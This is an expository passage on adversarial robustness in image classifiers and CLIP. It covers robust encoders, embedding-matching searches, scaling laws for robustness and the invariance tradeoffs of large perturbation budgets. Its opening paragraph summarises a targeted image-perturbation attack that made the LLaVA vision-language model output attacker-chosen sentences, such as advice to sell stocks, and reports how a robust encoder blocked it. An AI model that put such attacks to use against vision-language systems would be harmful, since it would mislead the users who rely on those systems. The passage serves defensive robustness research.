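Other systems that use CLIP benefit too. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, processes them with CLIP's encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped in the new encoder without retraining the rest. For each of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, they altered 25 pictures to try to make LLaVA output that sentence. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time, even at 2/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. The attack used 10,000 steps. With only 500, it was much less successful, which would have made the original encoder look safer than it was.

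Attackers can make LLaVA give a bad answer much more easily than an answer they choose. Without an attack, its average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks was 65.0 with the new encoder and 76.2 with the original. Attacks at 4/255 reduced the average to 26.3 with the new encoder, which is far better than the original's 1.0 but still a loss of more than half.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) builds on both methods. It brings text back into the fine-tuning, but uses high-quality text as guidance instead of a fixed list of class templates. It aims to improve robustness on tasks that CLIP hasn't been fine-tuned for.

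### Pictures that share an embedding

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used adversarially trained networks and changed a source image until its embedding was as close as possible to a target image's. Sabour and colleagues had earlier used a similar search.

The result still looked like the source with an ordinary ResNet-50, but like the target with an adversarially trained one. The search had no information about the target's appearance except its embedding, so the adversarially trained network's embedding must contain much of what a person would notice in the picture.

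They also limited how far the search could move from the source. In the ordinary network, a small change brought the input's embedding close to the target's, but in the robust network the embedding stayed far away until the limit was much larger than the perturbation budget used in training. Adversarial training had therefore changed the network well outside the balls it trained on. Searches that began from random noise also produced recognisable pictures, even when the target belonged to a class the network had never seen.

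This fits the third view, on which a network that has to ignore faint patterns must rely on ones that people can see. It doesn't prove that similar embeddings always mean similar pictures, because the search follows gradients and could miss a different-looking picture with a similar embedding. In a search by Salvatore and colleagues, most of the pictures that robust networks confidently assigned to a class still looked like noise. The results may differ because their search had to raise only one class probability, while matching a whole embedding means matching about 2,000 numbers.

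### How far the robustness goes

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.61% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 84.92% on clean images. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported 73.71% under AutoAttack, a stronger test, and 93.68% on clean images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network was better on both measures, which means that much of the clean accuracy loss in earlier networks wasn't necessary for robustness.

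The main changes were more data and larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million different generated images, with one real CIFAR-10 image mixed in for every seven generated ones. Another network trained entirely on generated images still reached 71.7%. These results agree with the theorems on sample size and with the gap in robustness between training and test images that Yang and colleagues found. It is much harder for a network to become robust only around images it has memorised when it trains on hundreds of millions of different ones.

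More of the same won't close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

In this formula, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same. When the curve is extended to perfect training pictures and unlimited computation, accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the paper's best network needed. This estimate extends the curve far beyond the measurements, which stop below 75%.

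To examine the remaining errors, the researchers showed people the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. People labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, roughly a quarter less than for the clean versions. The study classed 727 of the altered images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of those, most people chose the same wrong class as the network.

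Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is suggestive, but the three people were all members of the research team. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their score further.

Ordinary networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, and the perturbations that fool them don't fool people. Salvatore and colleagues still described networks this way in March 2026. But a very robust network sometimes changes its label only after an attack adds part of another object to the image, and people may then see that object too.

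Robustness also drops quickly when attacks exceed the budget used in training. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 lost more than half its accuracy when the attack budget doubled. On MNIST, a network trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

### When the ball is too large

A large enough ball around an input contains pictures that actually show something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how robust networks classify such pictures in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Jacobsen and colleagues had already shown that cross-entropy can leave a network insensitive to obvious changes, but here the robust training itself causes the insensitivity.

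They took 100 MNIST digits and tried to change which digit people saw while staying within the perturbation limit. For each digit, a program slightly shifted and rotated training images from other classes to find the closest match, then moved the digit as far towards that match as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

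With pixel values from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. The hand-made changes succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4.

They then tested a certified network, which provably gives the correct test label to at least 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong property, because the network still calls a picture a 3 after the change has turned it into a 5.

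An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits that the program successfully changed at a budget of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. There were at most a few dozen such digits, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But agreement with people also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues raised the training budget, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one.

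The measurements by Yang and colleagues did not reveal this problem because they cover only the images in the dataset. A picture that people would call a 5 can lie much closer to a 3 than any 5 in the dataset does. A budget of 0.3 can therefore be too large even though the closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart. The distances between CIFAR-10 images may overstate the safe budget in the same way.

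Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the in-between shapes rarely occur in the test set. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such data contain overly robust features, which predict the label and survive large perturbations but don't define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, but an image can have as many bright pixels as a typical 8 without being one.

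A different norm wouldn't solve this. For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. Under any of the usual norms, some larger changes leave the true label the same. With a training budget below ε*, the network may still fail on one of those larger, harmless changes, and with a budget above ε*, it has to ignore a change that matters. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19, but random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

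Choosing a separate budget for each picture doesn't help, since the argument already concerns a single picture. A distance would help if it always put pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels. But anyone who had such a distance could classify every picture by comparing it with one labelled example of each class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the right distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

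Knowing only part of the right distance can still help. Small shifts and rotations don't change which digit a picture shows, so Tramèr and colleagues added them to the attacks used in training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.
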